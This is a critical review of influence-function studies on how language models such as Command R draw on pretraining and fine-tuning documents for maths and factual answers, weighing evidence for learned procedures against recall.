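In a pair of slope questions from the 35B model with a correlation of 0.89, both answers state the formula, insert the points and work out the fraction in exactly the same words, with different numbers. One line passes through (94, 62) and (95, 19), the other through (90, 20) and (94, 64). In a pair from the 7B model with a correlation of 0.55, the answers also follow the same steps, and both end in a slope of -22, but one has fewer line breaks. Because the pairs come from different models, line breaks can't be assumed to explain the whole difference in correlation. The second pair does suggest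 that a shared result contributes little, since its answers were less alike than two answers with different numbers and an identical layout.

The arithmetic questions follow the same pattern. The answers to (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15 have nearly identical wording and a correlation of 0.94. The answers to (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6 use the same method but differ in some of their wording, and their correlation is 0.49.

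Similar layout can also produce a correlation between questions that require no method. One control question for the 7B model states that there are 21 kids in a bus and asks how many there are, and another does the same with 132 marbles in a jar. The model answered both by repeating the sentence from the question, and the correlation was 0.38, the highest that Ruis and colleagues found for a control question. The two factual answers with the highest correlation, 0.63, gave the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. Each is a single sentence that repeats the question and puts the answer in quotation marks.

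Another pair of control questions shows that layout is not the only superficial cause of correlated scores. The 35B model answered one with several sentences about slopes and the other with a single sentence about two bananas on a tree, yet the document scores for the two questions had a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was stronger among documents with negative scores (0.44) than among those with positive scores (about 0.2). Ruis and colleagues suggest that some documents may generally make this kind of answer less likely.

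They conclude that both the procedure and the layout contribute, and that correlations are highest when the two coincide. Their examples fit this conclusion but cannot separate the two causes, because no two answers use the same method in completely different layouts. The control questions vary the layout along with the method. A slope answer is a worked solution of several lines, while a typical control answer repeats the given number in a sentence or two.

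The influence formula makes the problem more serious, because a document's score depends on the query only through the query's gradient. If two answers had the same gradient, every document would get the same score for both, and the correlation would be 1. The correlation between two lists therefore mostly measures how similarly the two answers would change the model's parameters, and two nearly identical texts would change them in nearly the same way. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that gradients align by answer format and hardly at all by task, though they tested fine-tuning examples and treat the influence of pretraining documents as a separate matter.

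Numbers probably also contribute little to these scores. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the 3 after "7 - 4 =". This token adds only 0.01 nats to the answer's information content, whereas a choice between four equally likely ways to begin the answer adds 1.39 nats. A nearly certain token also has a gradient close to zero, because there is almost no room to make it more likely. A document that taught the model 7 - 4 = 3 would therefore get almost no credit for it in the score.

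Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers seemed to contribute very little to the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine the numbers. A simpler explanation, at least for sums this easy, would be that the model is nearly certain of the numbers, so they add little to the scores. Either way, a model that recalled all its subtractions and multiplications from memory could still produce high correlations between questions, because the rest of each answer would be the same.

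The correlations are evidence against the model recalling whole answers. A slope question with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100 can take several million forms with a whole-number answer, and the training data is very unlikely to contain most of them. The model nonetheless put the right coordinates into the right places of the formula, and the documents that made one such answer more likely tended to do the same for others. A method that works for any pair of points explains this better than recall does. The model could still recall the individual subtractions, since there are only 10,201 possible subtractions between whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a model of this size could store them all. The correlations are compatible with a model that has learned how to find a slope but recalls 19 - 62 = -43 from memory.

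### Influence per nat

Ruis and colleagues also compared how strongly documents influenced each answer. For each query, they ranked the documents with positive scores and added up their influence per nat over increasingly large portions of the ranking. At any point in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual questions than for reasoning questions. It also varied much more among factual questions, and for a few of them it was lower than for the reasoning questions. The differences were larger in the 35B model, and the pattern was similar for documents with negative scores.

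They take the low totals to mean that a model relies less on each single document when it reasons. They attribute the variation among factual questions to chance, because few documents contain an obscure fact and the sample may miss them all. Documents that show how to do a sum are common, so any large sample will include plenty.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the model might instead be recalling the contents of documents missing from their sample. The documents that matter most for the maths questions might be so rare that the sample contains none of them for any of the 60 questions, which would also produce low scores. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents they did find are clearly relevant, the scores of similar questions correlate, and the control questions behave differently. They also find it implausible that a model would depend on rare documents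 to subtract and multiply small numbers.

That last argument is convincing for the arithmetic questions, since results like 7 - 4 = 3 must occur throughout a web-scale corpus. It is less convincing for a slope question, because a particular subtraction of two-digit numbers is much rarer. The correlations do not help here either, as they describe only the sampled documents.

Influence per nat was much higher and more variable for both the factual and the reasoning controls than for the real reasoning questions. A model can answer a control question by copying from the prompt, without recalling anything from its parameters. If high influence per nat were a sign of recall, the controls should not show it.

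Documents may have less influence per nat on reasoning answers partly because those answers are longer. A longer answer has more nats in total, but a document's effects on different sentences can partly cancel. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of a 2-nat sentence by 0.02, or 0.01 per nat. In an answer of four such sentences, it might raise three by 0.02 and lower the fourth by 0.02. The total is then 0.04 over 8 nats, or 0.005 per nat. In the examples, factual answers and most control answers are a sentence or two long, while the reasoning traces run to several lines. Ruis and colleagues do not compare reasoning and factual answers of equal length, so some of the difference they found may come from length. Low influence per nat is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a method.

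### The share of the top documents

The total influence on an answer can be low and still come mostly from a few documents. In the 35B model, Ruis and colleagues found that the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This seems to be the reverse of what we would expect if the model relied more on recall for factual questions.

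Near the top of each ranking, influence roughly follows a *power law*, meaning that a document's influence is proportional to its rank raised to a negative exponent. A more negative exponent means that influence falls off faster and is more concentrated in the top documents. For questions that the 35B model answered correctly, the average exponent over the top 500 documents was -0.36 for reasoning and -0.32 for facts. These exponents imply that the 500th document has about 11% of the influence of the first for reasoning and about 14% for facts. The difference between the exponents is statistically significant but small.

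In the 7B model, the exponents for correct answers were -0.36 for reasoning and -0.34 for facts, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The difference disappeared when Ruis and colleagues included questions the model got wrong.

Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, so a factual answer would depend on many documents that repeat the fact, and its influence would be spread more widely. Most of the pretraining data is web pages and news, so there may also be more documents with relevant facts further down the ranking than documents relevant to a slope question. This explanation is plausible and agrees with earlier evidence that models memorize text they have seen often. But it also means that a wide spread of influence can be a sign of memorization, whereas they had first associated it with a general method. Since either account can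 explain the spread afterwards, it does little to decide between them.

Noise may have produced part of the result. The reasoning question with the steepest power law (exponent -0.45) asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The most influential document for the 35B model's answer is a snippet about a lunar eclipse in December 1946, as seen from Rawaki in the Phoenix Islands. It has nothing to do with slopes and shares almost no phrases with the question. This was the only query whose top document was unrelated to it, but Ruis and colleagues found apparently irrelevant documents more often in the 35B model's rankings, and not in the 7B model's.

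Earlier studies found that influence functions sometimes give high scores to unrelated documents with very large gradients, and nobody yet knows whether these documents really affect the answer. Ruis and colleagues doubt that noise explains the difference between the two kinds of question, since it should affect both equally. That would be true if noise were independent of the size of the real scores. But where the genuine influence is small, as it is for the reasoning questions, a few spurious scores of the same size would make up a larger share of the total and could make a ranking look steeper.

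Another weakness of the percentages is that they are the influence of the top documents divided by the sum of all positive scores, although negative scores may cancel a good part of that sum. Ruis and colleagues say it is unclear whether the calculation is sensible, and report it for completeness.

### The same questions in two models

The two models shared 36 prompts, 16 factual and 20 about slopes, so Ruis and colleagues could also correlate the two models' scores for the same question. The correlation averaged 0.02 overall and 0.03 for the slope questions. The highest, 0.19, was for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically. Every other correlation was below 0.11.

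Two different slope questions could thus have a correlation of 0.9 within one model, while the same slope question had almost none between the two models. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the 35B model relies on very different data from the 7B model. They link this to an earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on documents more abstractly related to the question.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the size of the 35B and 7B models' scores, using the 50,000 most influential documents for each shared question. For factual questions, 81% of the documents had a higher score in the 35B model, and the scores were 1.9 times as high on average. For slope questions, 54% were higher, and the average ratio was 1.3. They suggest that the larger model learns more from the same documents, mainly about facts. Among the 50,000 documents with the most negative scores, however, the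 35B model's scores were 1.53 times as large as the 7B model's for slope questions and 0.85 times as large for factual questions.

The lack of agreement between the models casts some doubt on the claim that the scores reveal procedural knowledge. A document that explains slopes well should help any model trained on it, and both models were trained on the same documents. Perhaps the models learned from different documents, or perhaps most of a score reflects the particular parameters of one model. In the second case, the high correlations between questions within a model would come largely from computing all its scores with the same parameters, and less from what the documents teach.

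However, many of the 5 million documents in the correlation have nothing to do with slopes, and their scores could hide agreement on the few that matter. Six documents that show how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for slope questions in both models, which suggests some agreement.

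## What the most influential documents contain

The correlations don't show what the documents are about. Ruis and colleagues therefore also read the highest-ranked documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer and, if not, how else they related to the question.

The analysis used rankings made by dividing each document's score by the size of its gradient. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) explains that after such a division, a document ranks high if it changes the answer a lot relative to how much it changes the model's predictions in general. That favours documents specific to one question, so if anything it should have helped documents containing the answer reach the top.

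### The search for answers

Ruis and colleagues searched in two ways. In the first, they drew up keywords for each question and looked for them in its 100 highest-ranked documents. The keywords for the question about the tallest mountain included "highest", "Mount Everest", "29029" and "8848", the mountain's height in metres. A program generated the keywords for the maths questions. It produced about fifty for the equation 5x + 21 = 91, from the numbers 5, 14 and 70 to phrases like "91 minus 21 equals 70". A document counted as a hit if it contained any one keyword, so every document with a 5 in it was a hit for this equation. The researchers then went through the hits by hand.

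The second search covered the top 500 documents for each question, whether or not they shared any keywords with it. Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, checked each document separately for the answer. For 4 + 2 = 6, its instructions allowed the sum to appear in words, in a story, in reverse order, inside a longer calculation or as 4X + 2X = 6X. They excluded sums with other numbers, such as 5 + 2, and rearrangements such as 6 - 2 = 4. Ruis and colleagues reviewed the hits by hand and confirmed that Command R+ had found every answer from the keyword search, as well as others.

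A factual answer counted as found only if a single document contained all of it. For a maths question, the answers to the steps could be in different documents, because a model might recall those answers separately and combine them.

| Result in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer present | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer present | 7.4% | 0% |
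| Occurrences of factual answers, counting repeats | 30 | 15 |
| Occurrences of reasoning answers, counting repeats | 2 | 0 |

For the 7B model, Ruis and colleagues report the reasoning result as 7.4% of the questions, and also say that they found an answer twice. In their blog post, they describe the percentages as shares of the questions that the model answered correctly. Each model answered 20 factual questions correctly, so 55% and 30% are 11 and 6 questions. The two models' figures are not comparable, because most of their factual questions were different.

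Some factual answers appeared in highly ranked documents. For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7 had the answer, and the first was a trivia list with nearly the same question. The artist who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans appeared in five of the top 500 documents, the highest at rank 3. A Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old climber gave the height of Everest, and a French article on Belgian politics mentioned Brussels as the capital. Ruis and colleagues found such foreign-language answers 8 times for the 7B model and 4 times for the 35B model. They did not search for them systematically and think they missed most.

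For the housefly question, the sixth most influential document for the 35B model was a pest control company's page that calls the larvae maggots. The 7B model also answered "maggot", but no document with that answer ranked highly for it, although Ruis and colleagues scored the same 5 million documents for both models. The 7B model must have recalled the word, because a model cannot deduce it. The same is true of the 9 correct factual answers from the 7B model and the 14 from the 35B model for which the search found no document containing the answer. So a model can recall an answer that no document in its top 500 contains. Chang and colleagues also found that the most influential passages for a fact often do not state it.

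The evidence in the table is the difference between the two kinds of question. If the models had recalled the steps of a sum the way they recalled the height of Everest, the steps should have appeared in the most influential documents about as often as facts like the height did. But the steps may have appeared less often for another reason. Documents get almost no credit for a token that the model is already nearly certain of, such as the 3 in 7 - 4 = 3. The model is probably less sure of the digits in 29,029, so documents can get more credit for them. A sum that the model had memorized perfectly would then be missing from the top of the ranking, just like a sum that it had worked out.

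### Step answers further down the rankings

The answers to the maths questions could also have been missing from the top 500 because they were missing from the sample. To check this, Ruis and colleagues used the keyword search and Command R+ on a subset of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in a document outside the top 500, and for one question they found the answers to both steps. One passage of their blog post gives 11 questions instead of 13. For the slope questions and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps outside the top 500.

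These numbers support the claim that the models had answers available and did not rely on them, but only for the arithmetic questions. For slopes and equations, the search found so few answers that their absence from the most influential documents is weak evidence that the models did not rely on them. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens might well contain no document that works out 19 - 62.

One of the documents outside the top 500 is a forum post by someone trying to arrange numbers into sums and products. It lists solutions such as "4+5=9", the first step of (5 + 4) * 2. It ranks 2,140th for that question, below the trivia page about Everest but above more than 99.9% of the sample. For another question, the two steps appeared in separate documents, ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. The second was among the 3,000 documents with the most negative scores, so by this estimate it made the answer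 less likely even though it contained one of the steps.

Ruis and colleagues also counted how many of the documents with answers ranked in the top 0.02%, which is the top 1,000:

| Documents containing | Model | Found | In the top 0.02% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a reasoning step | 7B | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| A factual answer | 7B | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| The answer to a reasoning step | 35B | 7 | 4 | 57% |
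| A factual answer | 35B | 17 | 15 | 88% |

Nine documents contained answers to individual steps for the 7B model. Four of them together formed the two complete answers found in the first search, and the other five each answered a single step that did not combine with others into a complete answer.

It is unclear what population these counts represent. Ruis and colleagues describe the subset they searched as random in the paper and as filtered by keywords in the blog post, and they do not give its size. The counts also seem to combine the search of this subset with the search of the top-ranked documents, since factual answers occurred 15 times in the top 500 for the 35B model, and 15 of the 17 documents with factual answers were in its top 1,000. If so, they searched the top of each ranking completely and the rest only in part, and every share in the table is too high. A random document has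 a 1 in 5,000 chance of ranking in the top 1,000, so even the 21% is far above chance, but uneven searching could produce much of that excess.

Comparing facts with steps is more informative than any single share if the search outside the top 0.02% was about equally good at finding both. It was probably worse at finding steps, because a step such as 5 + 4 = 9 can be written in many notations, and Ruis and colleagues expect that it missed more of them. If so, the true share of step answers that fall in the top 0.02% is even lower than the measured share, which supports their argument.

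For the 7B model, a gap as large as the one between 9 of 43 and 35 of 73 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times if the documents were independent. They are not quite independent, because several documents can answer the same question. For the 35B model, the equivalent figure is about once in eight, and more than half of the few documents with step answers were in the top 0.02%. The claim that models do not rely on the answers to reasoning steps therefore depends almost entirely on the results for 20 arithmetic questions in the smaller model.

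The documents also differ in how much of their text is relevant to the question. A page about Everest is mostly relevant to the question about Everest, while the forum post has "4+5=9" among dozens of other sums. The score covers a whole 512-token document, so a single useful line in an otherwise unrelated document may count for little.

### Documents that show how to do it

For questions about the slope between two points, the most influential documents often showed how to calculate it. Ruis and colleagues read the top 100 documents for each question and found 20 different ones that did this, 7 in code and 13 with equations.

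| Documents that calculate a slope, in the top 100 | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope questions with at least one | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances | 38 | 51 |
| Different documents | 18 | 8 |

Fewer documents were highly influential for the 35B model, and each appeared for about six questions on average, compared with two for the 7B model. This is consistent with the larger model's higher correlations between slope questions.

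One of these documents contains a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. It first checks whether the x-coordinates are equal, in which case the line is vertical and has no slope. Otherwise it divides y2 - y1 by x2 - x1, uses the result to find where the line crosses the y-axis, and puts both numbers into the equation. Another document is a multiple-choice question about a line through the points P and Q, in which the correct option is the same formula in mathematical notation.

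Neither document contains any coordinates, so neither can have supplied the answer to a particular slope question. This is the clearest evidence in the study that something other than stored answers influenced the models. It does not exclude recall altogether, because a model can memorize the formula. Many of the models' answers begin by stating that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, and a document with the formula makes that sentence more likely. The model still has to put the right numbers in the right places, and a page that only states the formula, unlike a worked example, does not show how to do that.

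The page of practice problems that ranks in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions is an answer sheet on PEMDAS, an American mnemonic for the order of operations (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and division, addition and subtraction). Each solution names an operation, carries it out and rewrites the expression, repeating these steps until only a number remains. One turns 8(6 - 2) ÷ 2(5 - 3) into 8(4) ÷ 2(2) and then into 32, with a note that multiplication and division go from left to right.

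The sheet ranks second for (5 - 3) * 12. It also contains half of one of the two complete answers the search found, because 5 - 3 becomes 2 in the line above. "5 - 3 = 2" is not written out, so finding that answer takes some knowledge of notation. In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues conclude that the sheet was influential mainly for other reasons, because most of the questions for which it ranked in the top ten do not involve 5 - 3. This conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the sheet's method or its layout mattered, because the 7B model's answers, like the sheet, name an operation, carry it out and move on to the next line.

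Slope documents made up only about 2% of the 7B model's top 100 lists and 2.6% of the 35B model's. To characterize the rest, Ruis and colleagues paired each question with each of its top 500 documents, which gave 10,000 pairs for each question type and model. They had Command R+ label each pair from a list, and a pair could get several labels.

For arithmetic, the most common specific label was similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger or smaller ones, which Command R+ gave to 4,691 pairs. It labeled another 4,038 pairs as code that contains arithmetic and 2,246 as similar operations on similar numbers. The first group is good evidence that the documents provide a method, because a document that multiplies numbers in the thousands cannot have provided the result of 3 * 7. For the slope questions in the 7B model, the order was reversed, with 7,312 pairs labeled as similar operations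 on similar numbers.

The labels are less convincing for linear equations. The most common label, used 13,434 times, was for documents that contain linear equations but do not solve them. (The count exceeds 10,000 because Ruis and colleagues merged two labels.) Only 2,415 pairs got the label for maths that solves an equation of the right form. Seeing many unsolved equations may help a model recognize and copy them, but it does not teach the steps for solving them. Linear equations were also the question type for which superficial similarities explained most of the correlations.

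Command R+'s labels were not very reliable. Ruis and colleagues had to discard the label for reasoning traces, meaning documents that spell out the steps to an answer, because Command R+ applied it to nearly every document. This is the property that matters most to the argument. In the blog post, they also describe a document that Command R+ twice labelled as having unsolved linear equations, though it clearly contained only inequalities. For the slope questions in the 7B model, Command R+ labelled 2,490 pairs as maths that calculates the slope between two points and 1,633 as code that does so, a far higher rate than the 38 appearances that Ruis and colleagues found by hand in the top 100 lists. They may have missed some documents, but Command R+ probably also applied these labels too freely. Without labels for a random set of documents, it is difficult to tell how unusual any of the numbers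 are.

### Code, StackExchange and trivia

Pretraining corpora combine several sources, such as web pages, Wikipedia, code and research papers. For each question, Ruis and colleagues divided each source's share of the most influential documents by its share of the pretraining data to get a multiplier. A source that supplied 1% of the pretraining data and 20% of the top 50 documents would have a multiplier of 20.

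For the reasoning questions, StackExchange had the highest multiplier in the top 50, at 50 for the 7B model and 62 for the 35B model. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, many of them about programming and mathematics. A source called Math & Trivia came next, at 24 and 21. For the factual questions, Math & Trivia had the highest multipliers (27 and 16), followed by Wikipedia (5 and 6). Because Math & Trivia combines mathematics with quiz questions, its influential documents probably differ between the reasoning and factual questions.

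Small sources can reach high multipliers more easily. A source cannot supply more than 100% of the top 50, so a multiplier of 62 means that StackExchange made up at most 1.6% of the pretraining data. Other code was a larger source with a smaller multiplier. Between the top 5,000 and top 50,000 documents, for reasoning questions it was about twice as common as in the pretraining data, and for factual questions about half as common.

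Ruis and colleagues also classified the documents by content, since a file from a code source may contain little code. For the 7B model, they took the 500 documents that appeared most often in the top 5,000 for the reasoning questions. Most of these were code, compared with only a small proportion of randomly chosen documents. They conclude that code is important for mathematical reasoning. Many developers also believe this, and other researchers have tested it by varying the share of code in the training data.

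This conclusion is doubtful because the same sources are also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. StackExchange, Math & Trivia and code all have high multipliers there, and most of the 500 documents that appeared most often in the bottom 5,000 were code.

A source can be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that scores from every source follow a bell curve centered on zero, but the standard deviation for code is twice that of the other sources. If the threshold is three standard deviations for the other sources, about 0.13% of their documents would score above it, compared with about 6.7% of code documents. The same would hold at the negative end, so code would have a multiplier near 50 at both ends, although its documents lowered the log-probability of the answers as often as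 they raised it.

The multipliers show that code documents have strong effects on the answers, whether positive or negative. Whether a model trained on more code would do better at these questions depends on the sum of these effects, which the multipliers don't give. Ruis and colleagues leave the question of which kinds of code have a positive or negative influence to future work.

StackExchange and code are also overrepresented at both the top and bottom of the rankings for the control questions, where the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. One control, for example, states the slope of a line and then asks for it. Code's influence on the reasoning questions therefore comes at least partly from something the controls share with them, such as mathematical vocabulary or a request to think step by step.

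In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues find two sources that are much less overrepresented for the controls than for the real questions. For the factual controls, which ask about fictional places, the source is Wikipedia, which does not cover those places. For the reasoning controls, it is a source that combines papers from the research archive arXiv with text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. They suggest that these sources may have a real influence on factual recall and reasoning, respectively. The Wikipedia result makes sense, which suggests that the comparison works. The result for research papers is more tentative because it comes from only ten control questions per model, and few research papers explain how to find a slope. However, they contain many formulas and derivations, which might be what matters.

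### Documents outside the sample

The main objection to these findings is that the sample may have missed the documents that most influenced the maths answers. If so, the method documents in the top 500 would have ranked far lower in the full corpus. Ruis and colleagues give three replies of differing strength, based on the content of the sample, the correlations and the control questions.

The relevance of the top documents is weak evidence, because a page on slopes would rank high within the sample whether or not a stronger document existed outside it. Ruis and colleagues also report that the sample contained many answers to reasoning steps that were not influential. This is better evidence, but it applies to the arithmetic questions, where the search found steps for 13 of 20, and hardly at all to the slope and equation questions.

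The correlations show that the typical document has a similar effect on different slope questions, but a few decisive documents outside the sample would barely change a correlation over billions of others. Missing documents explain little of the difference in results for the control questions. The source multipliers of the controls were quite similar to those of the reasoning questions.

By a rough calculation, if the sample missed all the decisive documents, there were probably fewer than 90 of them for each of the 60 reasoning questions. With 90 per question and none shared between questions, there would be 5,400 in total. If the corpus were as large as OLMo 2's, the sample would hold one document in 1,800, so it would contain about three of the 5,400 on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none. Fewer than 90 documents is not credible for a step like 7 - 4 = 3. It is possible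 for a subtraction like 19 - 62, although a model would then have to memorize thousands of such results from a few occurrences each.

Another argument against the objection, which Ruis and colleagues do not use in their replies, comes from the large variation in influence between factual questions. They suggest that it arose because the sample missed the important documents for some facts. If so, and if maths answers also depended on rare documents, influence should vary just as much between maths questions, with high totals for the few whose documents were in the sample. It varied much less. This makes the objection less plausible for all three types of question, though the variation could also be low because the maths answers are so similar.

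Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by training models with up to 8 billion parameters on an English web corpus of 160 billion tokens and then scoring all of its 365 million passages. They could do this because they compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stored it, so they needed only one pass over the corpus for any number of later questions. Ruis and colleagues instead compressed the gradients of the questions, and would have to process every document again to add a new question. The tests by Chang and colleagues were about facts, such as which country a college is in, and their corpus is only about 3.5% as large as OLMo 2's. A similar study of maths questions would show whether the step answers rank higher when no document is missing.

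## Influence studies of other models and of fine-tuning data

More than a year before the Command R study, Grosse and colleagues traced maths and programming answers in four pretrained Anthropic models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. This let them trace the same answer at different model sizes. The documents were 512 tokens long, as in the Command R study. For most experiments, they scored at least 10 million documents.

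### How the influential documents change with model size

One query, from GSM8K, asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer calculates 48 + 24 = 72 in steps. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues present an influential court text about an elevator accident, in which the clips are fasteners for the elevator car. They skipped five other influential documents that only repeated words such as "add". For the 52B model, the most influential document solves a trigonometry problem. The second explains why people's friends have more friends than they do on average, using a calculation that adds up the friends of four girls and divides.

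For a programming query, they replaced the variable names in a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, with letters like A and B so that documents could not match the query by its names. The document they give for the smallest model repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest model, one of the top three documents is a binary search in Java with ordinary names, and the other two are also relevant code.

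Model size mattered less for simple facts. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index", the top 100 documents often contained the necessary information at every model size. When the 52B model continued the Gettysburg Address, its top document was the address itself, with a score of 0.452, compared with 0.081 for the passage about friends.

In the largest model, these examples resemble the Command R results, with documents that state the fact for factual queries and documents that do related calculations for maths. But they are a few selected examples rather than a count over a set of questions. The answers also came from a larger assistant model, not the four models under study. The 810M model probably could not have solved the clips problem, so its scores show which documents would make the larger model's solution more likely, such as texts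 that repeat the word "clips". The change from shared words to shared subject matter may therefore partly reflect whether a model can do the task.

Grosse and colleagues also found that no single document accounts for an answer. In the eight queries they plotted for the 52B model, no document had an influence score above 1, while the answers contained far more than 1 nat of information. They conclude that many documents contributed to each answer, and they say the same of typical model outputs, so low influence per document doesn't distinguish maths from facts in their results.

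In the 52B model, influence on memorized quotations and simple facts was mostly in the upper layers, while influence on the clips problem and the binary search was mostly in the middle layers. When Grosse and colleagues computed scores from the middle layers alone, the top documents had the most abstract connection to the query. This suggests that the model stores quotations differently from ways of solving problems. Translation queries had the same pattern as maths, however, so the middle layers aren't specific to calculation.

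A document had a sizeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. In the reverse order, its influence fell to almost nothing. A page with the line "3 = 7 - 4" might therefore do little to help a model complete "7 - 4 =", even though it gives the answer.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether the passages that influence a factual answer are the ones that state it. They used 5,415 incomplete sentences as questions, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They ranked passages with their own influence method, TrackStar, and with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

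To test whether the chosen passages affected the model, the researchers trained the finished 8B model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for the top ten passages for each fact. They searched for passages first in 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where they knew which sentences state which fact, and then in the model's whole training corpus.

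| Passages | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact | all | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia sentences chosen by BM25 | 77% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences chosen by TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% |
| Whole corpus, chosen by BM25 | 85% | 0.83% |
| Whole corpus, chosen by TrackStar | 52% | 2.11% |

The search formula was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. TrackStar's passages also had more effect than sentences known to state the fact, even though many of the passages did not state it.

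Some of those passages mentioned only one of the two names in the question. Others supported a guess at the answer. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. A few passages were irrelevant, like the podcast announcement that ranked first for the question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

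The questions about names also show that factual questions are an imperfect test of recall. A model can get a person's place of death right without having stored anything about them, because Ethiopian names are often associated with Addis Ababa. This is less of a problem for the Command R questions, since a model can't guess the height of Everest, for example, from its name.

The finding weakens the inference that the Command R models did not recall the steps of a sum, which is based on how rarely the top 500 documents contained those steps. The inference assumes that the documents that state what a model recalls rank near the top. Chang and colleagues found no such passage in the top ten for about half of the facts they tested. This also held for the facts the model got right, for which a supporting Wikipedia sentence was in the top ten 49% of the time.

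The two searches differed greatly in depth, though. Chang and colleagues checked the top ten of 365 million passages, or one in 36 million, while the Command R study checked the top 500 of 5 million documents, or one in 10,000. To search as deeply, Chang and colleagues would have had to check about 36,500 passages per fact, and they would surely have found more supporting ones. We therefore can't use their result to predict how many answers the Command R lists should have contained. It does show that a missing answer is weak evidence by itself, and that the argument depends on the contrast between maths and facts.

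Differences in how common the information is complicate the contrast. The share of the top ten passages that state the fact rose as facts became more common, then fell for facts that occur in more than 10,000 passages. Chang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to faulty questions. They also suggest that the model learns very common facts early in training, after which further examples hardly change it. A result like 7 - 4 = 3 is presumably at least as common as those facts.

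Ruis and colleagues counted a maths answer as found only if they found the results of all its steps. Suppose the 7B model did recall both steps of an arithmetic question, and the search had the same 55% chance of finding each result as it had of finding a fact. It would then find both for 30% of the questions, or 6 out of 20. If very common results are harder to trace and the chance is 30% each, it would find both for 9%, or about 2 out of 20, which matches the two complete answers the actual search found for the 7B model. So the gap between 55% and 7.4% exaggerates the difference between facts and steps, and recall of very common results could explain much of what remains. The documents that showed how to find a slope without containing any coordinates are separate evidence for a learned method.

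Chang and colleagues also found that influence and support align more closely as models get larger and train longer. If this trend continues, searching the top documents for answers would test recall better in a larger model than in a small one.

### Influence within fine-tuning data

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning data with a method they call Infra. Like Ruis and colleagues, they used EK-FAC and left out the attention layers. They measured influence on the average log-probability of 100 answers that the model had got right, rather than on one answer at a time, so a score estimates how much a training example helps with a whole type of problem.

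In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on 100,000 maths problems with short solutions and 75,000 programming tasks. The examples with the most influence on GSM8K were mostly maths, and those with the most influence on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, were mostly code. But many code examples also had fairly high influence scores for maths, as did many maths examples for code. Maths examples from the two hardest of five difficulty levels had more influence on both tests than easier ones. Maths problems rewritten to include an unknown x had the most influence on code.

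The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-following model, on about 17,000 problems with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Hard maths and code examples again had more influence on maths than easy ones. For programming, easy code examples had more influence than hard ones.

Code's high scores for maths have the same weakness as in the Command R study. Kou and colleagues considered only examples with positive influence, and code may also have large negative effects. They mention that Sky-T1, another reasoning model, did worse at maths when its developers added programming problems to the training data, until they also added harder maths.

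Length may explain part of the effect of difficulty. An example's score is a sum over its tokens, and hard problems usually need longer solutions, so a harder example can score higher even if each step in it is no more useful.

#### The reweighting test

To test their scores, Kou and colleagues replaced easy maths problems in the 17,000 examples with hard ones, and hard programming problems with easy ones, and fine-tuned the model again. They also trained a model on easier maths and harder code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 programming problems.

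| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original mix | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder maths and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier maths and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original mix | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder maths and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B, easier maths and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

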